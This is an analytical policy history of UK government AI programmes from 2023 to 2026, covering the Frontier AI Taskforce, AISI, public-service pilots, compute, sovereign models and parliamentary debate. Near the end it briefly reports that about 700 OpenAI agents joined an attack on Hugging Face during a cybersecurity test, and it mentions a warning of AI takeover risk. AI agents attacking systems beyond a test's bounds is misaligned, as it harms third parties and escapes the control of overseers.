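The first pilots in public services were due by 24 October 2023. Six days later Hogarth published the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, which described new recruits, new partners and preparations for the summit but mentioned no pilots. He was writing about safety work, so he might have left out a pilot even if one had started.

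The Taskforce very probably missed its deadline and launched no pilots of its own. The stronger evidence for this is what Camrose told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked him how public services might make more use of large language models and where in government people were discussing it. Camrose did not mention a pilot, although one launched on time would have been the obvious example. He said that departments were identifying approaches one by one, and he gave teachers' paperwork and health data as promising areas. He did not expect models that served several departments until some time in 2024.

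Neil Lawrence told the Communications and Digital Committee in September that he had convened and chaired a group for DSIT to suggest projects to the Taskforce. Some ideas involved working closely with the teams that ran public services, such as call centres, so that Taskforce staff would understand the problems people faced there. The group had no defence project to offer because experts in that field were hard to reach. Lawrence called some of the proposals "really interesting and instructive" but did not say whether the Taskforce had taken any of them up, and what happened to them is unknown.

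Other parts of government were trying out AI during the same months. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of these, 37 per cent had already deployed AI, in 74 uses, and 70 per cent were piloting or planning more. The figures include older kinds of machine learning, such as image recognition, as well as language models. In AISI's founding paper, ministers mentioned NHS trials of AI for detecting breast cancer, but they did not credit the Taskforce with them.

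A different team ran the pilots that came closest to the April promise. In November 2023, the month of the split, the government launched the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) in the Cabinet Office. UKAuthority's *Government begins to build Incubator for AI team* reported that the Cabinet Office was advertising 30 posts for AI experts, product managers and others. One of the team's first tasks was to find out which government systems had data in good enough order for AI to use. Ministers' offices were also trying out "AI red boxes", which summarised the documents that civil servants prepare for ministers.

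Oliver Dowden said in *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good* that i.AI had started ten pilots by 29 February 2024. One looked for fraud and error in pharmacies, which Dowden said cost taxpayers £1 billion a year. Another summarised responses to public consultations and might save central government up to £80 million a year. A third was meant to help move asylum seekers out of hotels more efficiently. The pilots were much like the projects ministers had led people to expect from the Taskforce, and they began at most four months after its deadline.

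Dowden said Sunak had asked him to make Britain a world leader in public sector AI, "just as" it led in AI safety. Public sector AI therefore had a senior sponsor again, and i.AI reported directly to Downing Street. Dowden had also agreed with the Treasury that departments would get money for AI projects only if they worked with i.AI, which gave it a power the Taskforce had lacked.

Imperial College London's *Deputy Prime Minister sets out government plans for AI at Imperial* reported that the government would spend £110 million on introducing AI in public services, slightly more than the Taskforce's original budget. The auditors wrote that i.AI, the government's main team for adopting AI, expected to need £101 million over five years, or about £20 million a year. AISI, the safety institute, was getting about £65 million a year. By early 2024 the government was therefore funding both adoption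 and safety, but it planned to give AISI roughly three times as much a year as i.AI.

The National Audit Office still found nobody clearly in charge. DSIT had kept a policy role in public sector AI, the Cabinet Office's digital office was responsible for strategy, and i.AI was building the tools, but the draft strategy did not settle which department was accountable for carrying it out. Officials had estimated that AI could automate almost a third of the civil service's tasks, but had not worked out whether this was feasible or what it would cost. Seven in ten of the bodies surveyed said they had trouble finding or keeping staff with AI skills. The Taskforce would have faced these difficulties too, so it might have achieved little in public services even if its priorities had stayed the same.

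GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for users of the government's website, also came from outside the Taskforce. Dowden did not mention the Taskforce when he announced in February 2024 that the government intended to introduce the chatbot. The UK government's *AI Exemplars programme* lists it among DSIT's projects and describes how it finds relevant GOV.UK pages and writes an answer based on them.

It was a DSIT project because responsibility for adoption had moved again. By September 2024 i.AI had transferred to DSIT and had just over 40 staff, about 60 per cent of its intended size (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). In January 2025 it merged with the Cabinet Office's former digital teams to form a new Government Digital Service inside DSIT (UK government, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*). DSIT, which had kept public sector AI as a "policy function" in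 2023, now employed the people who built the tools.

Ian Murray, the digital government minister, told MPs in a letter that DSIT had closed four of those tools, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The four were Redbox, which helped civil servants summarise policy and prepare briefings; Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; Caddy, which supported advisers at Citizens Advice; and Medguard, which assisted pharmacists. DSIT kept Consult, which analyses consultation responses, and Extract, which digitises old planning documents.

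A pilot is meant to find out what is worth continuing, so closing one does not mean it failed. Murray said these pilots had shown that AI could make offices more efficient, but that several were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". This is awkward for the original idea of sovereign capability, because the government had built its own tools and, within about 16 months of launching them, preferred what was on the market. If the replacements run on American models, civil servants now work faster but Britain depends on foreign suppliers at least as much as before.

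### The computers

Ministers had promised the Taskforce a say in the £900 million for computing, but by September Hogarth spoke of computing as the department's decision. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the need for computers designed for AI was more urgent than the question of a British model, but called that need a "thorny challenge the department has to wrestle with".

Hogarth wrote in October that the Taskforce had supported DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, but he did not say what the support involved. He wanted the machine for safety research, and said the Taskforce could use thousands of advanced chips for large interpretability experiments, in which researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He did not mention training British models on the machine.

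AISI then received priority access to the AIRR, which includes Isambard-AI. Priority matters because researchers with large jobs compete for time on the same chips. The April plan would have used the Taskforce's influence to steer public computing towards British models, but after November that influence secured priority for AISI instead. Ministers did not exclude other users, and they continued to promise computing for other researchers and for businesses.

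Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, well above the 3,000 that the government's compute reviewers had asked for in March 2023, although they had wanted them straight away. AISI's share of the machine's time is unknown, so it is impossible to say whether its priority has disadvantaged other researchers.

The exascale supercomputer planned for Edinburgh fared much worse. The computing budget kept growing while Sunak was in office. In November 2023, the Chancellor added £500 million to expand the AIRR. Donelan (2024) told the Lords in April that the government had committed £1.5 billion to computing during 2023, including the Edinburgh machine and the AIRR. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, was to run a competition to supply the expansion.

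Labour won the general election in July 2024, and in August the new government shelved the £800 million Edinburgh machine and the £500 million expansion of the AIRR. It said the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting the money aside. Together they came to £1.3 billion, most of the spending Donelan had listed four months earlier.

The government reversed much of this decision within a year. In January 2025 it promised to increase the AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030, and in June 2025 it committed up to £750 million, nearly the original sum, to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. But the compute review had recommended an exascale machine by 2026, and the ten months between the cancellation and the revival made that date much harder to meet. It is unconfirmed whether the machine was running by late 2026.

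### The British model

Baroness Stowell ended the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's first hearing, on 12 September 2023, by asking Hogarth whether there would ever be a British sovereign large language model. He called it an "open question". He said that instead of paying to train a frontier model, Britain might get a similar result more cheaply by adapting an older open one. Training a frontier model in Britain would require tens of thousands of the best chips, he said, and he expected companies to have billion-dollar machines within a year. The Taskforce would look into the matter and give advice, but there was no deadline and he saw no reason to hurry.

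Hogarth did see an argument for owning a model. Earlier in the session he had asked whether officials should feed sensitive taxpayer data into a system run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or into one the government controlled. This argument is narrower than the AI Council's, because a model can process tax records well enough without matching the best in the world.

Neither of the Taskforce's 2023 progress reports includes a plan, a contract or a costing for a model. If Hogarth's team advised ministers on the subject, what it told them is unknown.

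By the end of November the question had passed to DSIT, and Camrose gave a similar answer. He saw advantages "in principle" in a sovereign model, but wanted evidence about what the next generation of models could do. Stowell suggested that the government might commission a developer to build one using public sector data, which would keep the data out of foreign hands. Camrose did not commit himself, but told the Communications and Digital Committee that Britain's investment in computing left it well placed to acquire a model later, and that he expected "compelling opportunities" over the following year.

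Five months later, Donelan rejected the committee's recommendation that the government explore a sovereign model, at least for the time being. She wrote that developing one was "not suitable, and indeed may not be feasible", citing an immature, fast-changing market and the cost of the infrastructure needed to maintain such a model. The government would watch the market and was working to improve open models for its own use.

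An immature market is a good reason not to spend $100 million on a model that would soon be out of date, but a weaker reason not to build a small model for a particular job. A small model could have cost much less and stayed useful after better models appeared. Donelan did not separate these options or publish a cost for either. But her work on open models was close to the cheaper route that Hogarth had described, and it offered limited independence. A government that has downloaded an open model can keep running it whatever the supplier does, but it still depends on the supplier for the next version.

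The cancellations of August 2024 weakened Camrose's case for waiting, because they removed much of the computing that was supposed to keep the option open. Not all experts outside government supported a British rival to GPT-4 either. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford machine-learning specialist and a member of the Lords, said in late 2024 that competing with the American companies on their largest models would be "pointless" because of the cost. He wanted the government to back British companies that made medium-sized models and to give them privileged access to public data, according to The Stack's *House of Lords homegrown "sovereign" British LLM plan slammed as "pointless"*. That would still have given Britain some capability of its own, and it was much closer to what £100 million could buy.

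### Contracts for British companies

In April 2023, the UK government said that buying AI for public services would create openings for British innovators. The outcome of this promise is the hardest to establish. Two British companies, Faculty and Advai, were among the Taskforce's partners by October, so some British businesses gained work from it. But they were helping with AI safety, and Hogarth's progress report did not give the value of their contracts. It is unknown whether the Taskforce ever bought a British product for a hospital, school or government office.

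Other public money reached British AI companies. Donelan listed £370 million of investment through the British Business Bank and £100 million for a programme to help businesses adopt AI. Both figures covered spending since 2014, and neither involved the government becoming a customer, which had been the point of the April promise. She included AISI's £100 million in the same list of investment in "UK AI capability", so ministers could count it as capability spending even though they had redirected it to safety.

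The government might also have supported a British supplier by buying its chips. Baroness Harding asked Camrose in November 2023 why nobody talked about Graphcore, a British company that designed AI processors. He replied that a chip factory would cost tens of billions of pounds and might well fail. That was a sensible objection to making chips, but the government could have bought processors from a British designer without building a factory. It bought Nvidia's for Isambard-AI, and SoftBank, a Japanese company, acquired Graphcore in July 2024. Nvidia's chips were the standard choice for AI researchers, so favouring a British supplier might have produced a less useful machine.

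In 2026 the government still had not decided when to build technology itself and when to buy it. DSIT had planned to publish a strategy in March covering this and how to involve small companies. Murray paused it because he wanted officials to concentrate on saving money by renegotiating large technology contracts. Global Government Forum reported in May that his letter gave no new publication date.

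### Which losses the change of priority caused

The turn to safety is the best explanation for the missing pilots, because it took up the Taskforce's whole budget four months before the deadline. It probably also ended the plan to use that budget to support British suppliers, but this is less certain because the record on contracts has gaps.

A different government cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer for reasons to do with the public finances, not because of the turn to safety. The machine had its own budget, and the ministers who put safety first increased spending on computing from £900 million to £1.5 billion. However, the Taskforce's influence over how the computers would be used did change with its priorities.

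The British model belongs in neither group. Ministers had never clearly promised one, and their stated reasons for not developing it would also have applied if the Taskforce had stayed focused on capability. The turn to safety may have made the idea easier to put off, since the people meant to examine it were working on safety instead.

| April 2023 promise | Owner after November 2023 | Outcome | Main cause | Evidence |
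|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public service pilots within six months | DSIT for policy; i.AI for building tools | No Taskforce pilot known; i.AI had started ten by February 2024 | Turn to safety | Fairly strong: Communications and Digital Committee; Dowden |
| Public purchasing that helps British innovators | DSIT for policy; individual departments as buyers | Safety work for Faculty and Advai; public service contracts unknown | Probably the turn to safety | Weak: Frontier AI Taskforce |
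| A Taskforce role in directing money for computing | DSIT | Help in setting up Isambard-AI; priority access for AISI | Turn to safety | Strong on access, weak on use: UK government |
| An AI Research Resource | DSIT, with UK Research and Innovation | Isambard-AI opened in 2025; £500 million expansion shelved in August 2024, new expansion promised in January 2025 | Later budget decisions | Strong on the 2023 plans: Donelan |
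| An exascale supercomputer | DSIT | Shelved in August 2024; up to £750 million committed in June 2025; status in late 2026 unconfirmed | Later budget decisions | Strong on the original plan: Donelan |
| "Sovereign" capability, which many took to mean a British model | DSIT | No plan, contract or costing known; rejected for the time being in April 2024 | Cost and a fast-changing market | Strong on the decision: Donelan |

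## The parliamentary dispute over the focus on safety

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee told the government that it had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee had spent the autumn of 2023 studying how large language models would develop over the next three years, and had taken evidence from 41 expert witnesses. It objected that ministers were neglecting business, research and the everyday harms of AI. It still wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies.

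### Hogarth's case for safety first

At the committee's first hearing, on 12 September 2023, Hogarth defended his "sequencing" of the Taskforce's work, which put security risks before benefits. His argument holds only if delaying work on security would do more harm than delaying the benefits. His example was WannaCry, a ransomware attack that disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and did about £90 million of damage. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, also stressed speed. She said that after the first IVF birth in 1978, Britain had taken 12 years to pass a law on embryo research, and that it did not have 12 years to deal with AI.

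Hogarth had a point, because nobody can undo an attack, while a hospital can still benefit from a useful tool it adopts a year late. But some opportunities are lost if they are delayed. Ben Brooks of Stability AI warned the committee that a few companies could come to dominate AI as they had dominated search and cloud computing. A British start-up that missed the first public contracts might not survive to bid for later ones. WannaCry is also an awkward example for Hogarth, because testing OpenAI's models does not prepare a hospital's computers for an attack. The committee later cited attacks on the NHS to show how damaging even modest gains for attackers could be when systems were badly prepared.

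Hogarth's team was too small to do everything before the summit, but the government had other staff. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor, asked the committee why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work, since the United States had put its own task force under the deputy defence secretary. He was "a little nervous about all this attention on quite a small investment" when the main public research funder had about £7 billion a year. If ministers had given either the security work or the public service pilots to another team, they would not have had to do one before the other. They did something like this in November, when they launched the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence.

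Hogarth told the committee that his recruits would assess risks and also help "to apply AI to public services". Some skills carry over, since a researcher who can fine-tune a model to reveal a cyber risk can fine-tune another to sort letters from taxpayers. But the researcher also needs to understand the service. Lawrence had learned at Amazon that specialists who did not work closely with the teams using their tools "just deployed things that did not work".

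The second stage had no date, and Hogarth stopped being responsible for it in November. He had told the committee he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and was seeing "a tangible benefit in day-to-day life". AISI's remit covered only safety.

### The case for more attention to opportunities

Brooks presented France as the alternative. The French spending he cited, €40 million for open-source AI and €500 million for wider innovation, came to roughly £460 million, more than four times the Taskforce's budget. The comparison is imprecise because Brooks did not say how long France would take to spend the money, and Britain had separately promised £900 million for computing.

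Brooks's main argument was that most businesses and public services would not need a frontier model, a point that did not depend on his company's interest in such spending. He said Stability AI had adapted Meta's Llama 2 within days of its release, and that the result was briefly the best open language model in the world. Users downloaded it about 300,000 times in a month. A hospital could inspect a model like this and run it without sending patients' data to a foreign company.

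Wendy Hall, who had asked MPs for a sovereign model in February 2023, told the Lords that the government had since "pivoted" to "the tunnel of safety and security risks". She considered safety important, but thought ministers were neglecting other parts of their 2021 National AI Strategy, especially skills, industry adoption and support for the sectors that AI would disrupt.

Moez Draief, the managing director of Mozilla.ai, argued that neglecting industry would eventually damage safety work too. People often learn the skills that safety research needs by working on commercial models, he said, and Britain could not take advantage of AI unless it was "involved in building or testing models". Draief also favoured open models, so he had a view about which part of the industry to support. The Royal Academy of Engineering similarly warned that Britain would probably lose influence over international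 standards if it did not quickly become a centre for developing and using AI.

Draief was largely right about where safety experts came from, since AISI's senior recruits included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Britain hired them without owning either company. The Taskforce was also already preparing to test models, one of the two activities Draief had asked for.

The Academy's warning had not come true by November 2024. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records Lord Vallance, by then a minister at DSIT, telling peers that AISI had tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before and after deployment. AISI had also worked with the United States to launch an international network of safety institutes. A year may be too short for a country to lose its influence, but Britain had gained some without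 a frontier model of its own.

### The complaint that the safety work was too narrow

Other critics wanted the government to focus on different risks. Baroness Harding told Hogarth that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She reminded him that Mary Warnock, whose report had shaped the embryo law, was a philosopher, not a biologist, and she doubted that a "single-discipline task force" could design good safeguards. Hogarth replied that he would appoint more members, and he pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, the GP on the board, who could describe what happens when patients arrive having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT.

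The government had meanwhile closed two groups of advisers with wider interests, depriving both the capability campaigners and the experts on present-day harms of an official platform. On 7 July 2023, DSIT announced that it had disbanded the AI Council, the committee that had campaigned for a British model. On 9 September it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body set up in 2018 to advise on the use of data and AI.

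The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that ministers did not publicly announce the closure of the CDEI board. The board's eight members had dealt with systems already in use, such as those that predict welfare fraud. Lawrence, the interim chair, sat beside Hogarth at the Lords hearing three days after the closure. He told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the decision and that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. Another former member said anonymously that the Taskforce was "very focused" on generative AI and longer-term security issues that it had yet to define.

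The closures do not prove that the Taskforce pushed the other advisers out. A former CDEI official said ministers had lost interest in the centre over a period with four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. DSIT said it had appointed the board for a fixed term and now wanted to consult a broader group of experts. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that the government needed greater agility and was still interested in responsible innovation. Officials can consult a pool of experts more flexibly than a standing board. But the old board kept minutes, and its members had more opportunity to raise unwelcome subjects than experts who wait for officials to call them.

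### What the committee concluded

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the government's work remained balanced even though its public language had changed. The spending figures support her. Donelan, the Technology Secretary, later put the government's investment in AI capability since 2014 at more than £3.5 billion, of which AISI accounted for £100 million, or less than 3 per cent. Even the £400 million promised to AISI by the end of the decade was much less than the £1.5 billion ministers committed to computing in 2023. The committee also noted smaller programmes, including a £400,000 competition to make AI fairer and BridgeAI, a scheme that helped businesses adopt AI.

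Camrose conceded more than McLean. He acknowledged that the "tone" of the government's work had veered between innovation and risk, and he hoped to give the two "equal emphasis" in future.

The House of Lords committee wrote that the government was "not striking the right balance" and risked making Britain dependent on a few foreign technology companies, an outcome the AI Council had feared in December 2022. It wanted ministers to return to the National AI Strategy, publish more prominent reports on its progress and direct more funding to responsible innovation. It also asked the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to AISI.

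McLean and the committee could both be right, because the committee was criticising where ministers directed their attention as well as their spending. In 2023 the safety team had a chair who reported to the Prime Minister, while a deputy director was responsible for AI capability. Ministers could correct that imbalance without moving much money.

The committee also worried about regulatory capture, which it thought could happen through lobbying, or because officials lack technical knowledge and rely on a small circle of industry experts. Members wanted DSIT to measure how new rules affected competition, consult the public on proposed technical standards and have people systematically challenge its policies. When they asked Camrose what the department was doing, he spoke of removing barriers for small companies and offered no new safeguards.

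The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the change in policy. But it thought DSIT had told the public too little about how it was managing his conflicts of interest. The committee recommended that, within six months of any similar appointment, the government publicly confirm the arrangements for managing conflicts.

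### Buying, building or commissioning a model

The committee recommended that the government study whether to acquire a sovereign language model for its own use. Members considered three ways to acquire one.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an existing commercial model | Quick and cheap | Little control over safeguards, bias and privacy; dependence on the supplier | Too risky |
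| Build a model from scratch | The most control | A costly, high-risk research project | Unsuitable for government |
| Commission a developer to build one | Government sets the standards and runs the model on its own secure computers | Some risk remains | Might strike the right balance |

If the government commissioned a model, the developer would train it and give the government a licence to run it. Departments could then adapt smaller versions using Britain's public data on health, geography or the environment. The government might also open some of the facilities to researchers and companies. The committee thought it was too early to use any language model in the legal system or in running critical infrastructure.

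Epoch, a research group, told the committee that renting enough computing power to train a model might cost $40 million to $100 million. It put the cost of building and maintaining the infrastructure for a language model at $300 million to $600 million. The Taskforce's £100 million (about $125 million) would have covered the rental but not the infrastructure. The committee did not separately estimate the cost of its preferred option.

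Commissioning was a sensible compromise, but it would have produced a weaker kind of sovereignty than the AI Council had wanted. As with an open model, the government could have kept running its copy but would have depended on a developer for the next version. The committee also did not require the developer to be British, so an American company could have fulfilled the contract if it was willing to hand over a copy of its model. Companies that keep their models closed might well have refused.

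### The government's response in 2024

Donelan replied in April 2024 that getting the balance right was already "a key priority". She cited a £7.4 million pilot fund for training, an £800 million package to free up the time of public service staff, and a new forum in which business leaders discussed adopting AI. She agreed that AISI needed a range of skills, and said that its partners included ethicists and that it would appoint more experts on AI's effects on society. She pointed to the department's existing policy on conflicts of interest, which required new members of AISI's research unit to declare theirs. She rejected, for the time being, the proposal for a sovereign model.

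Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications Committee, wrote to Donelan on 2 May that she was pleased the government agreed with the committee's "assessment of the stakes, trends and overarching approach". By then the sharpest disagreement was about AI companies' use of copyrighted work. In the same letter, she called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to the committee's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

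In another letter from DSIT on 16 May, Donelan again described the government's approach as balanced. She said the government had brought in technical experts "without compromising our impartiality" and stressed that AISI would not decide regulation. She did not concede that ministers had concentrated too much on safety in 2023. Labour won the general election seven weeks later.

### The debate of November 2024

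By the time the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, the new government had cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer but had not yet published its plan for AI and growth. Stowell told peers that the greatest danger was "failing to seize the opportunities". She cited an estimate that France had spent €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60 per cent more than Britain. Most of that period came before the Taskforce, so the turn to safety cannot explain most of the gap.

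Several peers had given up on a British rival to the leading models but still wanted some national capability. Labour's Lord Knight asked whether Britain had "already missed the boat" and might do better to build public services on existing models. Baroness Wheatcroft, who had served on the committee during the inquiry, asked for a "middle way" on sovereign models.

Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford machine-learning specialist and a director of a company that used AI in healthcare, had the most detailed proposal. He wanted a set of medium-sized models trained on linked NHS records, which he considered a unique resource because the NHS provides most of the healthcare for 98 per cent of the population. NHS staff would use the models free, while universities and companies would pay. Tarassenko expected the project to fund itself within five years, but did not say what it would cost to start. His plan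 resembled the NHS model that Hall had described to MPs in 2023.

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, thought the committee had taken existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity, too lightly. He pointed out that it had given the subject seven of its report's 259 paragraphs. He argued that society should pay to reduce even a small chance of such a disaster, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance. Lord Griffiths, a committee member, said he had disagreed when its specialist adviser urged members at the start not to dwell on the negatives. The committee, which had warned DSIT against groupthink, had therefore begun its inquiry with a preferred emphasis.

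Vallance went further on safety than the previous government by promising binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models and a legal footing for AISI. On the cancelled supercomputer, he said exascale machines and AI computing were different, and that the machines in Bristol and Cambridge mattered more for AI. Stowell accepted the distinction but thought the cancellation still sent a "mixed message". Vallance called the question of sovereign models "crucial", according to Hansard, but made no commitment to acquire one.

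### How the committee's forecasts have fared

The committee looked about three years ahead, to early 2027, and expected models to become larger and much more capable, possibly through sudden leaps. Models did become much more capable, though only partly by becoming larger. Less than ten months after the report, Tarassenko told peers that developers were shifting their attention from ever-larger training datasets to making models reason step by step when they answered.

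The committee's forecast that open models would multiply without overtaking the best closed ones has held up well. In December 2026 the best open models are still some months behind. The committee also expected developers to automate some AI development work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours.

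The committee's view of cyber risk is now out of date. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, had told members that language models made attackers more efficient but not dramatically more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. That July, according to the independent evaluator METR, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Hogarth's decision to start with cyber risks looks better now than it did to many of his critics in 2023, although it does not explain why the rest of the government had to wait.

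The committee thought a catastrophe, which it defined as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage, was unlikely within three years. AI has not caused one so far. The committee was "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and thought it highly likely that they would not within a decade. One reason for its doubt was that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, as Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, told members. In 2026, AI agents often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

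Members also hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as understanding of the technology grew, but it has increased among some experts. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a member of the Taskforce's original advisory board, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

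## How sovereign AI returned as a separate programme

In January 2025 the Labour government took up sovereign AI again, and soon gave it its own unit and budget. AISI kept its separate funding and continued testing models, so ministers no longer had to choose between sovereign AI and safety when allocating money. Both programmes still depended on American companies, and the US government's actions in June 2026 showed the extent of that dependence.

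### The Action Plan and the Sovereign AI Unit

Matt Clifford, who had led the design of the 2023 Taskforce, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* for Keir Starmer's government, which published it on 13 January 2025. Most of his 50 recommendations concerned computing, data, skills and the use of AI in public services and business. Clifford also wanted Britain to make AI as well as buy it, so the last part of the plan proposed a unit, UK Sovereign AI, that could invest in British AI companies, form joint ventures with them and offer them public data and computing. He also recommended that the government keep supporting AISI. The plan therefore assigned the 2023 Taskforce's two aims to separate bodies.

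Clifford's version of sovereignty focused more on companies than on a national model. A government that backs several companies can still succeed if some of them fail, whereas the single British model that the AI Council wanted in 2022 would have concentrated the risk in one project. But owning a share in a company does not entitle the state to use its products, and a foreign firm may later buy the company, as SoftBank bought Graphcore.

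By the end of 2025 the Sovereign AI Unit had "up to £500 million", according to a letter from Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Kendall, 2025). She did not say over how many years. The ceiling was well above the £360 million that The New York Times gives as the government's backing for AISI, so for the first time since 2023 the headline sum for capability was larger than the one for safety. Kendall appointed James Wise, of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, to chair the unit.

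The unit can invest, but its other powers are less clear. Kendall wrote that it would also use procurement, regulation, data, talent and computing to help promising companies, although other public bodies control most of these. For example, the NHS decides who may use patients' records, and Kendall did not claim that the unit could overrule it.

The unit's two investments when she wrote were £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium that aims to speed up drug discovery, and support for a £5 million fellowship for young scientists who work with AI. Together they came to less than 3 per cent of the ceiling, and neither was a stake in a company that might become one of the "national AI champions" Kendall hoped for.

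The same letter contained a separate, more inventive promise that the government would spend up to £100 million on AI hardware from promising British start-ups once the hardware reached a high-performance benchmark. This closely resembles an advance market commitment, the tool that Blair and Hague had admired in the Vaccine Taskforce. It suits chips much better than it suits "AI capability" because engineers can measure whether a chip has reached the benchmark.

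### A definition without a measure

The committee had asked Kendall how the government defined sovereign AI capability, how much of it Britain had and how to track it. She answered the first question by writing that sovereign capability was about ensuring that Britain had "what it needs to become a global leader in AI". This meant domestic infrastructure for developing and running AI systems, and British companies able to compete with the established ones.

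That is more of a definition than ministers offered in 2023, but it describes a successful industry better than it describes independence. Britain could have dozens of thriving AI companies and still lose a model its hospitals relied on if a foreign government cut off access. Kendall said sovereign capability would benefit security, but she did not explain what Britain would do in that case. She covered control over computers and, instead of owning a model, the growth of British companies. She did not cover secure access to other people's models, which was the kind of sovereignty Britain was relying on.

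On the other two questions Kendall gave a list of spending, including £250 million for computing that British researchers and start-ups could use free. She had been more precise about life sciences a few pages earlier, where she proposed to count the companies in the FTSE 350, those worth more than £10 billion and those floating on the stock market. She could have proposed a similar measure for AI, such as the number of essential public services that could keep running for a month without a foreign model. MPs can use the spending figures to check whether the money has been spent, but not whether Britain has become any more sovereign.

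### The state as an early customer

The Chancellor, John Healey, launched the first competitions under a £100 million Sovereign AI procurement scheme on 31 August 2026. According to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, each competition starts with a problem faced by a public body. Companies apply with technology that is past early research but not yet proven in real use. Officials and independent experts choose the winners, who then build and test a demonstrator with the department concerned.

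The first four problems were quite different. The health department wanted systems to automate paperwork and coordinate care in the NHS. The business and science department wanted more efficient AI computing, and the Ministry of Defence wanted to connect its data securely to frontier AI. The National Cyber Security Centre wanted ways to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

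The scheme revives the procurement promise of April 2023, and the headline sum is the same.

| | April 2023 promise | August 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million, shared with "foundation model infrastructure" and everything else | £100 million for procurement |
| Customer | Public services in general | A named public body for each competition |
| Terms for small companies | None announced | Upfront payments where appropriate; companies keep their intellectual property |
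| Deadline | First pilots within six months | None announced for the demonstrators |
| Target | None | None announced for wider adoption |

The second version is better designed, mainly because someone in government has already said what they need and agreed to try it. The 2023 Taskforce would have had to find a willing hospital first. The terms also help small companies, which often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash or track record of larger ones.

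The UK government hopes the technology will spread across the public sector after a successful demonstration, but the announcement does not commit any department to buying anything beyond the demonstrator. Departments also change their minds about tools that work, as DSIT did with four of its own in 2026.

The scheme also does not necessarily reduce dependence on the United States. The strongest publicly available models are American, so a British company that won the defence competition might well build its product around one of them. The company would own its software, but the Ministry of Defence would still have a problem if the model became unavailable.

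### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, a month after the Action Plan. The UK government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team, whose early work included looking for ways to stop abusers using AI to make images of children. The institute was also to work more closely with defence scientists and the intelligence community.

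The main loss was work on social issues. Ministers said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", whereas the Taskforce had demonstrated class bias in a model at Bletchley. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with a new team and an explicit exclusion, although most of the institute's researchers probably did carry on as before.

Fears about uncontrollable AI persisted after the renaming, so "Security" was a somewhat narrow name for the institute's work. In a statement recorded by the UK Parliament, ministers cited a warning from Yoshua Bengio's international report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them. Ministers also wanted AISI to test models from every country, whether or not they were openly released.

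Ian Hogarth said in the same announcement, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". This was largely true of his own priorities, since he had put cyber and biological threats first in 2023. But AISI's founding paper had also covered effects on society, and that part of the remit was now smaller. If "the start" means April 2023, the claim is wrong, because at that time ministers treated safety mainly as a condition for adoption.

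Critics of the new name worried about the institute's partnership with defence scientists. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security, and warned that frontier models have security weaknesses. The criticism was premature as a description of AISI, whose stated job was to assess the risks with the defence scientists, not to install the models, but it looks better as a prediction about the government, given the defence competition that followed 18 months later.

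### Nineteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company's statement in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It would therefore have covered a British engineer working in California. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. LBC reported that the company also asked Amazon's cloud business to withdraw them for "all users in all regions".

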